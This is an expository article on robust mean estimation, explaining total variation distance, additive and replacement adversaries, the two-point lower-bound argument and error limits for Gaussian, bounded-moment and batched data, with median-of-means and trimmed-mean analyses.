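# Lower bounds on robust mean estimation and what they imply for learning from poisoned data

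## Estimating an average when some of the data are false

Robust mean estimation means estimating the average of a population from data of which some are false. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1960s, at first because real measurements contain gross mistakes and the models they assumed fitted the data only roughly. It now also matters in machine learning, because companies train models on text, clicks and ratings from strangers, who can submit false data on purpose. Engineers call this data poisoning. Much of the theory concerns limits on accuracy. If an adversary controls a fixed share of the data, no method can exceed a certain accuracy, however much data it collects.

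A platform asks 1,001 users to rate a product with any number they like. Honest ratings follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on 6, and most fall between 4 and 8. The sample mean, which is the sum of the ratings divided by 1,001, is then close to 6. But if 1,000 of the ratings sum to 6,000 and the last user enters 94,100, the sample mean becomes 100. That user could have produced any other mean by entering a different number. The median, which is the 501st rating in sorted order, barely changes. Changing one entry shifts each of the others by at most one place in the order, so the median can move only as far as a neighbouring rating, and near the middle of 1,001 honest ratings, neighbours are about 0.0025 apart. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, proved that, in general, changing one of N Gaussian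 points moves the median by an amount of order 1/N.

Many false accounts are harder to withstand than one. If false accounts supply 10 percent of all ratings, every one of them enormous, the median rating is about 6.14. It stays there even if the platform grows to a million users, as long as false accounts still supply 10 percent of the ratings. This share is called the contamination fraction and is written ε, so here ε = 0.10. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that, for one-dimensional Gaussian data, the median of a large contaminated sample lies within an amount of order ε of the true mean. This means that the error is at most a constant times ε, where the constant does not depend on ε, the number of points or anything else that varies in the problem.

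### Error and spread

An estimator is any rule that turns data into an estimate, such as the sample mean or the median. If the platform asks d questions, each user's d numerical answers form a point in d-dimensional space, and the estimator returns a point in the same space. Its error is the Euclidean distance between the estimate and the true mean μ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Small mistakes in many coordinates therefore add up. For example, a mistake of 0.1 in each of 100 coordinates gives an error of 1.

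How accurately a mean can be estimated depends on how widely the honest data scatter. When each data point is a single number, the usual measure of scatter is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation σ, which is 1 in the ratings example. When each data point is a list of d numbers, the covariance matrix Σ, a table with d rows and d columns, describes the scatter. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the entry in row i and column j measures how much coordinates i and j rise and fall together. The variance in the direction of any vector v of length 1 is vᵀΣv.

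Two summaries of this table recur in the theory, and confusing them can change a bound by a factor of d. The total variance is the sum of the diagonal entries (the trace). The largest directional variance is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most (the largest eigenvalue). With 100 independent coordinates, each of variance 1, the total variance is 100 and the largest directional variance is 1. If the 100 coordinates were all copies of one variable with variance 1, both would be 100.

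Total variance determines ordinary sampling error. The sample mean of N honest points has an expected squared error equal to the total variance divided by N, so 10,000 honest points with 100 independent coordinates, each of variance 1, leave an error of about 0.1. Directional variance matters for poisoned data because false points do the most harm when they all shift the mean in the same direction. *Lecture 15*, MIT lecture notes by Bahng and Zhang (2026), describes the geometry. An honest point with 100 such coordinates typically lies at a distance of about 10 from the mean, so false points at that distance look unremarkable individually. Yet if they make up a share ε of the data and all lie in one direction, they shift the sample mean by about 10ε. Honest points scatter by only about 1 along that direction, so a statistician who checked it would see the false points about ten standard deviations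 from the mean. Some guarantees require knowing both kinds of variance. *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (2026) notes that Minsker's results on robust mean estimation assume the statistician knows the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

### Total variation distance

Describing how much an adversary can disguise requires a measure of how much two distributions differ. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. For example, a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.50, and a bent coin might do so with probability 0.51. Their probabilities of heads differ by 0.01, as do their probabilities of tails, so the total variation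 distance is 0.01.

The number also measures how often the two coins must disagree when one random draw decides both, which is the useful meaning here. Suppose a computer draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1. The fair coin shows heads if u is below 0.50, and the bent coin shows heads if u is below 0.51. Each coin still shows heads with its usual probability, and the two disagree only when u lands between 0.50 and 0.51, in one toss out of a hundred. Probabilists call such a joint arrangement a coupling. University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) proves that, for any two distributions, the lowest rate of disagreement that a coupling can achieve is exactly the total variation distance.

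The proof constructs the best coupling explicitly by laying the two probability curves over each other. With probability 1 minus the distance, both samples get the same value, drawn from the region under both curves. Otherwise, each sample gets a separate value, drawn from the region under its own curve and above the other.

An adversary can use a coupling to choose which data to change and how. By changing a little over 1 percent of a long record of fair tosses, the adversary can give it exactly the statistics of the bent coin. The extra allowance is needed because the number of disagreements in N tosses varies around 0.01N, but the probability that it exceeds 0.01N by any fixed percentage falls exponentially as N grows. Similarly, the distance between two Gaussian distributions of ratings with standard deviation 1 and means of 6.0 and 6.1 is about 0.04, so an adversary who changes roughly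 4 percent of the ratings can make one population look like the other.

### Four adversaries

Adversaries differ in how they can change the data and in what they know when they act. An additive adversary can add false points but cannot remove honest ones. A replacement adversary replaces a fraction ε of the honest points with false ones. Either kind may be oblivious or adaptive. An oblivious adversary knows only the distribution P of honest data and which estimator the platform will use. An adaptive adversary also sees the drawn data before acting.

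| | Oblivious | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | All N points come independently from a mixture: P with probability 1 − ε, a distribution of the adversary's choice with probability ε | (1 − ε)N honest points come from P; the adversary reads them and adds εN points |
| Replacement | All N points come independently from a distribution of the adversary's choice within total variation distance ε of P | N honest points come from P; the adversary reads them and replaces up to εN of them |

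Someone who opens fake accounts on the ratings platform is an additive adversary. Someone who takes over existing accounts or gets honest reviews deleted is a replacement adversary. If the ratings are public, both are adaptive.

Papers use the table's terms inconsistently. The oblivious additive model is usually named after Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964, but Bahng and Zhang use his name for the adaptive replacement model, which others call strong contamination or nasty noise. Some work on regression, such as *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025), uses "oblivious" for a much weaker adversary, against whom the error can shrink to zero as the amount of data grows, even when most observations are corrupt.

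None of the models requires that anyone corrupt the data on purpose. An analyst who assumes a Gaussian distribution when the real one lies within total variation distance ε of a Gaussian faces the same problem as someone with an oblivious replacement adversary. Bahng and Zhang point out that this kind of mistaken assumption was the original statistical motive for the theory.

Replacement is at least as powerful as addition, because the mixture in the upper left cell lies within total variation distance ε of P and a replacement adversary can therefore always produce it. With ε = 0.10, an adversary who only adds high ratings moves the median from 6 to about 6.14, while one who also removes the lowest tenth of the honest ratings moves it to about 6.25. Doubling ε roughly makes up for an additive adversary's inability to delete points, at least in the simple problem of deciding which of two known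 distributions produced the data. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, proved that the number of points needed against replacement at level ε is at most a constant times the number needed against addition at level 2ε, and that no factor below 2 is enough for every pair of distributions.

Doubling ε can require many more data points, though. The same paper constructs distributions for which even a proportionally tiny increase in ε raises the required number of points by a polynomial factor. It also shows that a test tuned to an ε slightly below the true one can fail completely, with the sum of its two error probabilities tending to 1. In practice the platform doesn't know ε, so tuning a defence closely is risky.

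Rescaling ε does not close the gap between adding and deleting points in harder tasks. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) studies learning a whole distribution when the learner knows only the class it belongs to. Any class learnable from clean data remains learnable after additive corruption, but removing points makes learning impossible for some classes.

An adaptive replacement adversary can imitate an oblivious one. It couples P with the distribution the oblivious adversary would have chosen and changes the points on which the two disagree. This requires a budget slightly above ε to cover chance fluctuations, and it fails with exponentially small probability.

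### What the adversary gains by seeing the data

Oblivious adversaries cannot in general imitate adaptive ones against a given procedure. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) give the toy example of a procedure that tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is divisible by 100. An oblivious adversary can barely alter the probability of acceptance, since the remainder after division by 100 is close to random whatever the coin's bias. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and force either answer by changing at most 50 tosses.

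The procedure is silly, and there is a general repair. The repair is to collect a larger sample than the procedure needs, let the adversary corrupt it, and run the procedure on a random subset. The adversary cannot foresee the subset, so carefully coordinating the false points does not help it. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that this repair works against every additive adversary. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the proof to all the usual kinds of corruption. If a procedure needs n points against an oblivious adversary, it is enough to collect a sample of order n⁴ times the squared logarithm of the number of values that a corrupted record can take. The adaptive adversary is then no more dangerous than the oblivious one.

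"Equivalent" in that title therefore means equivalent up to a possibly much larger sample, and some tasks do require a larger sample. The clearest example is testing whether the mean of a Gaussian is zero. The tester receives points in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, and must decide whether the true mean is zero or at least α away from zero in an unknown direction. With clean data the test needs about √d/α² points, far fewer than the d/α² required to estimate the mean to accuracy α. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) establishes, up to logarithmic factors, how many points the test needs when a fraction ε of them is corrupted. Against an adaptive adversary, who sees the data first, it needs the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴. Against an oblivious adversary, who does not, the formula has four terms, but when the dimension is very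 large the largest is dε³/α⁴, which is smaller than dε²/α⁴ by a factor of ε. In such high dimensions, with 1 percent of the data corrupted, the test therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many points against an adaptive adversary as against an oblivious one.

Canonne and colleagues showed that the adaptive figure holds even for an adversary who can only add points. The adaptive adversary's advantage therefore doesn't depend on choosing which honest points to delete, which their oblivious adversary can't do because it deletes only at random. They also found that the gap between the two adversaries seems to disappear for fast algorithms. They gave a polynomial-time test that achieves the adaptive figure, and they proved that a broad class of efficient algorithms needs as many points even when the adversary is oblivious. This is strong evidence but not proof, because some efficient algorithm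 outside that class might do better.

On infinite domains the gap can be infinite. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows that some class of distributions can be learned against an oblivious additive adversary but not, with any number of points, against an adaptive additive one. A deleting adversary would remove certain points from a sample of one distribution so that it resembles a sample of another. The paper's adversary reverses this, adding such points to a sample of the second distribution so that it resembles a sample of the first. The result is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's bound, which grows with the number of possible values and so gives no guarantee when that number is infinite. Lechner, Bie and Kamath call the task somewhat contrived.

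Canonne and colleagues note that adaptive and oblivious adversaries have equal power in mean estimation, where the statistician needs on the order of d/α² points against either. Their power also appears to be equal in covariance estimation and linear regression. Vallinayagam and colleagues found that it is nearly equal for choosing between two known distributions, after an arbitrarily small proportional change in ε. Canonne and colleagues also ask whether keeping training data secret is a partial defence against poisoning. It could be when testing whether a mean is zero, if the tester can use a slow algorithm. Secrecy helps very little when estimating averages, because an adversary who knows roughly what honest users say does not need to read their entries.

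In the related problem of learning from labelled examples, limited computing time can make it matter whether an adversary chooses which examples to falsify. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who may falsify a random subset of the examples with one who chooses the subset after seeing all of them. The two are about equally harmful to learners with unlimited time, and to efficient learners that must cope with any distribution of examples. But when the distribution is fixed in advance, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are learning problems that an efficient algorithm can solve to high accuracy when a share η of the examples, chosen at random, is falsified. On the same problems, no efficient algorithm reaches even 51 percent accuracy when the adversary chooses which examples to falsify, even if it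 falsifies only a share η/1000. The theorem holds with any constant in place of 1000.

### Minimax error and unavoidable error

A limit on what estimators can achieve has to cover all of them, including those that nobody has invented. The minimax error does this: it is the error of the best possible method in the worst case that the assumptions allow. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, write out its square for an adaptive replacement adversary as

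inf over estimators μ̂, sup over true means μ, sup over adversaries, of E‖μ̂ − μ‖²,

where E is the average over the random draw of the data, inf picks the smallest attainable value and sup the largest. The order matters. The statistician commits to an estimator first, and the true mean and the adversary's strategy are then whatever suits that estimator worst.

The worst-case error depends heavily on what is assumed about the honest data. If every honest user is certain to report the same number, the statistician can take the majority value and make no error, as Bahng and Zhang observe. At the opposite extreme, Diakonikolas and Kane describe distributions on the line in which a single value, equal to the mean, has probability ε and every other value has probability zero. With clean data, the statistician can find the mean by waiting for a number to appear twice. A replacement adversary can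 remove the repeats, which leaves no information about the mean. Useful theorems lie between these extremes and assume, for instance, that honest data are Gaussian or that their variance has a known bound.

For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ in every direction, and ε well below one half, Peng and Neykov's formula gives a squared minimax error of the order of the larger of σ²d/N and σ²ε². The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. The second does not depend on N, so the unavoidable error, which is the minimax error that remains as the amount of data grows without limit, is of order σε. Ignoring constants, if a platform has 100 questions, σ = 1 and 2 percent false accounts, adding users reduces the error until there are about 250,000 of them. After that, the false accounts are the larger source of error, and further growth leaves the error near 0.02.

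The minimax error is a worst-case quantity, so a real attacker may do much less damage. A clumsy attacker who enters 94,100 on a product page does no damage if the platform uses the median. The bound means only that no estimator can guarantee a smaller error against every attacker the assumptions allow.

### False records and false users

So far each user has supplied one point. On real platforms people can contribute many, so the share of false records can differ widely from the share of false users. Suppose 10 of 1,001 accounts are false and post 100 ratings each, while every honest user posts one. The adversary then controls 1 percent of the users but just over half of the records. If the platform pools all records, no estimator can reliably recover the honest average. If it first averages each user's ratings and treats each user as a single point, ε = 0.01.

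*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) studies a setting in which every user sends a batch of records and a fraction of the users may send anything. If f of the N users are corrupt and each user sends m records, the contamination fraction is ε = f/N. When m = 1, the model reduces to the case of single records.

Larger batches help because the average of m independent records from one honest user has standard deviation σ/√m, compared with σ for a single record. When all honest users draw from the same distribution, a false user who wants to pass as honest must keep their average within this narrower range, so the limit on accuracy shrinks too. *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users* (2021) proves that no algorithm can reliably achieve an error below the order of rε/√m when the records lie in a known ball of radius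 r. With a hundred records per user, this lower bound is ten times smaller than with one.

That gain depends on honest users being alike. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) models crowdsourcing with honest users who each draw from a slightly different distribution. Averaging a user's records doesn't remove these differences, because a user who dislikes a product will still dislike it after a hundred ratings.

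## Why more data does not remove the error

Suppose the ratings platform has a million users, 10 percent of the accounts are false, and honest ratings follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. The honest average could be 6 with the false accounts rating high, or 6.28 with the false accounts rating low. An adversary who chooses the false ratings carefully can make the overall distribution of ratings identical in both cases, so the platform cannot tell which average is correct. Another million users would not help, because their ratings would follow the same distribution.

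### The two-point argument

This example is a case of the two-point argument, which proves a limit on every estimator at once. It has four steps.

1. The assumptions allow two honest distributions, P and Q, whose means are a distance g apart.
2. The adversary can corrupt data from P so that the observed points follow some distribution Z, and can corrupt data from Q so that they follow the same Z.
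3. The statistician has only the observed points, so the estimate has the same distribution whether the honest data come from P or from Q.
4. No single number is closer than g/2 to both means.

Therefore, no estimator can guarantee an error below g/2. The estimate may vary with the random draw, but every possible value is at least g/2 away from at least one of the two means. So under at least one of P and Q, the error is at least g/2 with probability at least one half.

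The number of points N does not appear in any step of the argument. A billion draws from Z contain no more information about whether P or Q is the true distribution than a hundred draws do. This holds even if the statistician knows P, Q, ε and the adversary's whole strategy. A platform that always answered 6 would make no error if the average were 6, but would be wrong by 0.28 if it were 6.28. Answering 6.14 limits the error to 0.14 in both cases, and no method can guarantee a smaller error.

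Whether step 2 is possible depends on the adversary and on the total variation distance between P and Q. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a textbook chapter, constructs Z for each kind of adversary. For a replacement adversary, Z can be the distribution whose probability curve lies halfway between those of P and Q. The distance from Z to either one is half the distance from P to Q, so a budget of ε is enough whenever P and Q are within 2ε of each other.

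An additive adversary cannot remove honest points, so Z must include all of them whether they come from P or Q. The adversary therefore builds Z from the upper outline, which follows whichever curve is higher at each point. If P and Q are at distance δ, the area under this outline is 1 + δ. Dividing by 1 + δ gives a probability distribution in which honest data make up a share 1/(1 + δ) and false data the remaining δ/(1 + δ). The false share is at most ε as long as δ is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. An adversary who could only delete points would use the lower outline instead and succeed whenever δ is at most ε.

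None of these constructions requires the adversary to see the drawn data, so the limits hold even against oblivious adversaries. Adaptive adversaries can do at least as much harm.

### Gaussian data

Take two Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and t. Their curves cross at t/2, so the event whose probability differs most between them is that a value falls below t/2. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a Gaussian value with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x. The event has probability Φ(t/2) if the mean is 0 and Φ(−t/2) if the mean is t, so the total variation distance is

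Φ(t/2) − Φ(−t/2).

This distance is the area under the standard bell curve between −t/2 and t/2. That strip has width t, and the curve's height at its centre is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. So for small t the distance is about t/√(2π), a result also proved in the University of Washington notes.

An additive adversary can disguise a distance of about ε between two distributions. Setting t/√(2π) equal to ε gives the gap between their means, t = √(2π)·ε, or about 2.5ε. Half of that gap is √(π/2)·ε, or about 1.25ε. With a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, no estimator can therefore guarantee an error below about 1.25εσ against an additive adversary. A replacement adversary can disguise twice the distance, which raises the limit to about 2.5εσ. If 1 percent of the data is false, these limits are 0.0125σ and 0.025σ.

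*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) states the additive limit in terms of total variation distance. It proves that the distance between the true Gaussian and the estimated one cannot fall below ε/2 plus a term of order ε². Multiplying ε/2 by √(2π) gives 1.25ε again.

The median attains these limits. Suppose the true mean is 0, the variance is 1, and an additive adversary places every false point far to the right. In a large sample, the share of all points below x is then (1 − ε)Φ(x). The median is the point b where this share reaches one half, so

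Φ(b) = 1 / (2(1 − ε)).

Moving false points from the far right to anywhere else cannot lower the share of points below b. So no additive adversary can push the median above b or, by symmetry, below −b.

The two-point argument leads to the same equation. Two Gaussians whose means are 2b apart are at distance 2Φ(b) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε), the largest distance an additive adversary can disguise, gives Φ(b) = 1/(2(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.10 the solution is b = 0.14, which is why enormous ratings from 10 percent of accounts move the platform's median from 6 to 6.14. Against a replacement adversary, both calculations give Φ(b) = 1/2 + ε, so b is 0.25 at 10 percent. So for one-dimensional Gaussian data and large samples, no estimator has a better worst-case guarantee than the median, even by a constant factor.

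University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) proves a weaker bound, about 2.5εσ, on the median's error against adversaries who can only add points. The proof allows for the median moving as far as the 1/2 + ε quantile of the honest data, but only an adversary who can also remove honest points can push it that far.

### Data with bounded variance

Many quantities are far from Gaussian. Suppose the platform asks users how much they spent on repairs last year. Most spent nothing and a few spent a lot, so the platform assumes only that the standard deviation of honest answers is at most $100. In a very large survey, 99 percent of users report $0 and 1 percent report $1,000. If everyone is honest, the average is $10. If 1 percent of the accounts are false and supplied all the $1,000 reports, the honest average is $0. The responses are the same in both cases, so no method can guarantee an error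 below $5.

The University of Washington notes give the general version. The distribution P puts all its probability at 0, while Q puts 1 − ε at 0 and the remaining ε at σ/√ε. The mean of Q is ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε, and its variance is ε · σ²/ε − (σ√ε)² = σ²(1 − ε), which is within the assumed limit of σ². The data follow Q both when P is the true distribution and an additive adversary places false points at σ/√ε, and when Q is the true distribution and the adversary does nothing. Since the two means differ by σ√ε, the unavoidable error is at least σ√ε/2.

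With 1 percent of the data false, σ√ε/2 is 0.05σ, four times the Gaussian limit. At 0.1 percent, it is about 0.016σ, nearly 13 times the Gaussian limit. Removing false accounts therefore lowers the error limit much more slowly when the platform knows only the variance. To halve the limit in that case, the platform has to remove three quarters of the false accounts.

The constant 1/2 can be improved, because the adversary does nothing when Q is the true distribution. In a stronger construction, a share of about ε of the honest points lies near σ/√ε under one possible true distribution and near −σ/√ε under the other. The adversary adds whichever group is missing, so the observed data contain both groups in either case. The two means are about 2σ√ε apart, so the error is at least about σ√ε, or 0.10σ when ε is 1 percent.

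The median is a poor choice here even with clean data. If 60 percent of users spent nothing and 40 percent spent $200, the standard deviation is about $98, and the median is $0 while the mean is $80. The trimmed mean works better. In the version analysed at the University of Washington, the statistician discards the highest and lowest 2ε fractions of the points and averages the rest. If the adversary can only add points and ε is below one quarter, the error is at most of order σ√ε plus ordinary sampling error, with probability at least 90 percent.

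The proof bounds how far the points that survive trimming can lie from the true mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, implies that at most a share ε/2 of honest points lie further than some constant times σ/√ε from the true mean. Suppose a point above that range survived. Then the discarded top 2ε of the data would all lie above it. At most half of those discarded points can be false, so at least a share ε would be honest points outside the range, which exceeds the limit of ε/2. Every surviving point therefore lies within order σ/√ε of the true mean. False points make up a share of order ε of the surviving points, so they can shift the average by order ε times σ/√ε, which is σ√ε.

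Trimming also discards honest points, which shifts the average. But if the standard deviation is σ, any share p of the population contributes at most σ√p to the average deviation from the mean. Since p is of order ε, this shift is again of order σ√ε. The same inequality shows why the lower bound cannot be of larger order than σ√ε. The distant points in Q contribute almost exactly as much to the mean as a share ε of honest data can, and the adversary imitates that contribution.

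### Why an outlier detector does not remove the limit

Even a good outlier detector cannot reliably identify false points, because an unusual report may be honest. In the repairs survey, any detector would flag the $1,000 reports, which lie ten standard deviations above the rest. Deleting them is correct if false accounts wrote them, but if honest users did, it removes everyone who had a repair bill, and the platform reports an average of $0 when the truth is $10. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives the possibility of honest outliers as the reason robust estimation needs assumptions about honest data.

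In the Gaussian example, most of the false ratings fall where honest ratings are common. If the honest average is 6 and 10 percent of the accounts are false, the adversary draws false ratings from the region where the bell curve centred on 6.28 rises above the one centred on 6. All of them exceed 6.14, and about 86 percent lie between 6.14 and 8.14. They are exactly the extra high ratings that honest users would have given if the average had been 6.28.

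With a million ratings, the platform could see that the observed curve is slightly broader than a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and conclude that someone had tampered with the data. But because the curve is symmetric around 6.14, the platform could not tell whether the false ratings were the high ones or the low ones, so it could not undo the attack.

The two-point argument also applies to an outlier detector followed by an average, because the combination is an estimator that takes the observed data and returns a number. In each pair of cases, the false points in one case look like honest data from the other, so a rule that removes them in the first case removes honest points in the second. A detector could do better with information from outside the data, such as proof of identity, because step 3 would then fail.

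Detectors still prevent much larger errors. Removing every rating of 94,100 restores the sample mean when an attacker is careless, but a careful attacker loses very little by avoiding such values. The median depends only on how many points lie on each side of it, so if 10 percent of the ratings are false, they move it as far when they lie between 6.14 and 9 as when they are enormous.

Checking whether many points lean in the same direction can expose false points in high dimensions, but it does not help against the pairs above either, because the data has the same distribution under both truths.

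### The modulus of continuity

The Gaussian limit is proportional to ε and the bounded-variance limit to √ε, but both come from the same calculation. Among all pairs of honest distributions that the adversary can disguise as each other, one looks for the pair whose means are furthest apart. As a formula,

ω(δ) = sup |mean(P) − mean(Q)|, over all allowed P and Q within total variation distance δ.

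The modulus of continuity, ω(δ), measures how far the mean can move when the distribution changes by a small amount δ. The two-point argument shows that the unavoidable error is at least half of ω(ε/(1 − ε)) against an additive adversary and half of ω(2ε) against a replacement adversary. For Gaussian data, ω(δ) is about 2.5δσ. For data with bounded variance, it is of order σ√δ, since a small share of the points can lie far from the rest and have a large effect on the mean.

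A similar function governs estimation from clean data. Donoho and Liu (1991), in *Geometrizing Rates of Convergence, II*, measured the difference between distributions by Hellinger distance, a relative of total variation distance that reflects how many draws it takes to tell two distributions apart. They proved that, when the quantity of interest is linear in the distribution and the class of allowed distributions is convex, the minimax error with N clean points is within constant factors of ω(1/√N). As N grows, 1/√N shrinks to zero, and normally so does the error. With poisoned data, the error also depends on pairs of distributions at a distance of order ε, which does not shrink as N grows.

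Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, combine the effects of limited data and contamination in one theorem. For any family of distributions and any measure of error, the minimax error against an oblivious additive adversary is at least of the order of the larger of the minimax error with clean data and the modulus at ε/(1 − ε), which represents the effect of contamination. The theorem also applies to quantities other than means, such as the main direction in which data vary, when only a few coordinates matter and the variance along that direction exceeds the rest by λ. In that example, contamination causes a squared error of order (ε/λ)², so the same share of false data causes more error when λ is smaller.

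There is a general argument that an estimator can come close to these lower bounds. Suppose the statistician could see the observed distribution Z exactly, and a replacement adversary has moved it at most ε from the true distribution P. The statistician picks the allowed distribution closest to Z. This choice is at least as close to Z as P is, so it lies within ε of Z and therefore within 2ε of P. The error is at most ω(2ε), twice the lower bound. *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals* (1988) established in general that choosing the closest allowed distribution is at most twice as sensitive to contamination as the least sensitive method that is correct on clean data.

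In practice the statistician sees N points and not Z. A finite set of points is at total variation distance 1 from every smooth curve, so one cannot simply pick the nearest curve. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, avoid this by comparing candidates in pairs. For candidates P and Q, they take the set of values where P's curve is higher, count the share of observed points in that set, and prefer the candidate whose predicted share is closer. Each point adds at most one to the count, so a false point has no more influence than any other, however extreme it is. If P and Q are more than 2ε apart, the probabilities of choosing wrongly under P and under Q add up to at most

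4·exp(−N(δ − 2ε)²/2),

where δ is the distance between P and Q.

Suppose 1 percent of the ratings are false and the platform wants to know whether the average is 6 or 6.1. The two Gaussians are about 0.04 apart, which exceeds 2ε = 0.02, so more data helps, and with 50,000 ratings the bound is about 0.0002. If the choice is between 6 and 6.02, the distance is only 0.008. An additive adversary can hide a difference that small, so no number of ratings will settle the question.

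The pairwise comparison does not use ε, which is convenient because, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody can estimate ε from the data when the false points may follow any distribution. Huber's own test for the same problem has the smallest possible error. It takes the ratio of the two candidates' curves at each observed point, caps very large and very small ratios so that no single point decides the result, and multiplies the ratios together. The statistician must know ε to use this test because the right caps depend on it.

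### Limits for other kinds of honest data

The bounded-variance pair also shows how the limit changes with stronger assumptions. Suppose the honest data satisfy E|X − μ|ᵏ ≤ σᵏ for some k of at least 2. This is a bound on the k-th moment, which restricts distant values more severely as k grows, and k = 2 is the case of bounded variance. Again compare a distribution concentrated at 0 with one that moves a share ε to a point a. The moved points contribute about εaᵏ to the k-th moment, so a can be as large as σε^(−1/k). The means then differ by

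ε·a = σε^(1−1/k).

The error is σ√ε for k = 2 and σε^(3/4) for k = 4. As k grows, the exponent of ε approaches 1, its value in the Gaussian case. According to the University of Washington, the proof for the trimmed mean extends to these assumptions and gives an error of the same order.

Sub-Gaussian data satisfy bounds on all moments. Their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, so the probability of a value more than s away from the mean is at most 2·exp(−s²/(2σ²)). A share ε of the points can therefore lie about σ√(2·log(1/ε)) from the mean, where log is the natural logarithm. Moving these points from the original mean to that distance shifts the mean by order σε√(log(1/ε)). Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no estimator can do better than this order, even for one-dimensional data whose variance is exactly 1.

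The logarithm is absent for Gaussian data because a Gaussian's exact shape is known. Changing a Gaussian's mean shifts the whole curve, which changes the share of points on either side of the original centre and so moves the median. A distribution known only to be sub-Gaussian can have a few extra points in one tail that move its mean but leave the centre unchanged.

Symmetry helps for a similar reason. In *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise*, Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026) allow honest data to have heavy tails but assume finite variance. They found that the unavoidable error is of order σ√ε in general, which is the bounded-variance rate. It falls to order εσ, the Gaussian rate, if the honest data scatter symmetrically around the mean or if the distribution of that scatter is known. A few distant points on one side of an otherwise symmetric distribution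 are suspicious, since honest data would have matching points on the other side.

The table compares the limits for one-dimensional data, in units of σ.

| Honest data | Formula | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 10% | Status of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, additive adversary | about 1.25ε | 0.00125 | 0.0127 | 0.140 | Exact |
| Gaussian, replacement adversary | about 2.5ε | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.253 | Exact |
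| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.0026 | 0.021 | 0.15 | Rate only |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.0056 | 0.032 | 0.18 | Rate only |
| Bounded variance | √ε/2 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.16 | Valid lower bound, rate exact |

The Gaussian entries come from solving the exact equations for b, so the additive figure at 1 percent is 0.0127 rather than the 0.0125 given by the approximation 1.25ε. For the rows marked "rate only", the true limit is the entry times an unknown constant. These rows show how the error changes with ε, but they are not precise enough for close comparison with other rows. At 10 percent, for example, the bounded-variance entry is smaller than the fourth-moment one, although bounded variance is the weaker assumption. The two-sided pair described above roughly doubles the bounded-variance entries and removes this anomaly.

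### Does median-of-means reach the limit?

Median-of-means is a popular robust estimator in machine learning. The statistician divides the N points at random into equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. Averaging makes skewed data more symmetric, so the median of the block averages lies close to the mean. Taking the median also protects against blocks that contain false points.

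de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, worked out how close this method comes to the limits against an adaptive replacement adversary. Each false point can spoil only one block. There are at most εN false points, so with more than 2εN blocks most blocks remain honest. Each block then has fewer than 1/(2ε) points, or fewer than 50 when ε is 1 percent. The average of m honest points has standard deviation σ/√m, and with m of order 1/ε this is of order σ√ε. The median of the block averages is off by about as much. Median-of-means therefore attains the bounded-variance rate, and de Juan and Mazuelas proved this for every ε up to 0.4.

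Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already stated the same rate for large samples in *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Incremental Learning*, adapting it from earlier work. De Juan and Mazuelas also treated data with infinite variance, for which only a k-th moment with k between 1 and 2 is finite. Median-of-means attains the best possible rate there too, which is ε^(1−1/k). With k = 1.5 and 1 percent of the data false, that rate is 0.22, compared with 0.10 for finite variance, ignoring constants.

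De Juan and Mazuelas proved that the method's worst-case error on light-tailed (sub-Gaussian) data is of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible order is ε√log(1/ε). When 0.1 percent of the data are false (ε = 0.001), these are 0.010 and 0.0026, ignoring constants. The ratio between them is almost four, and it grows as ε falls.

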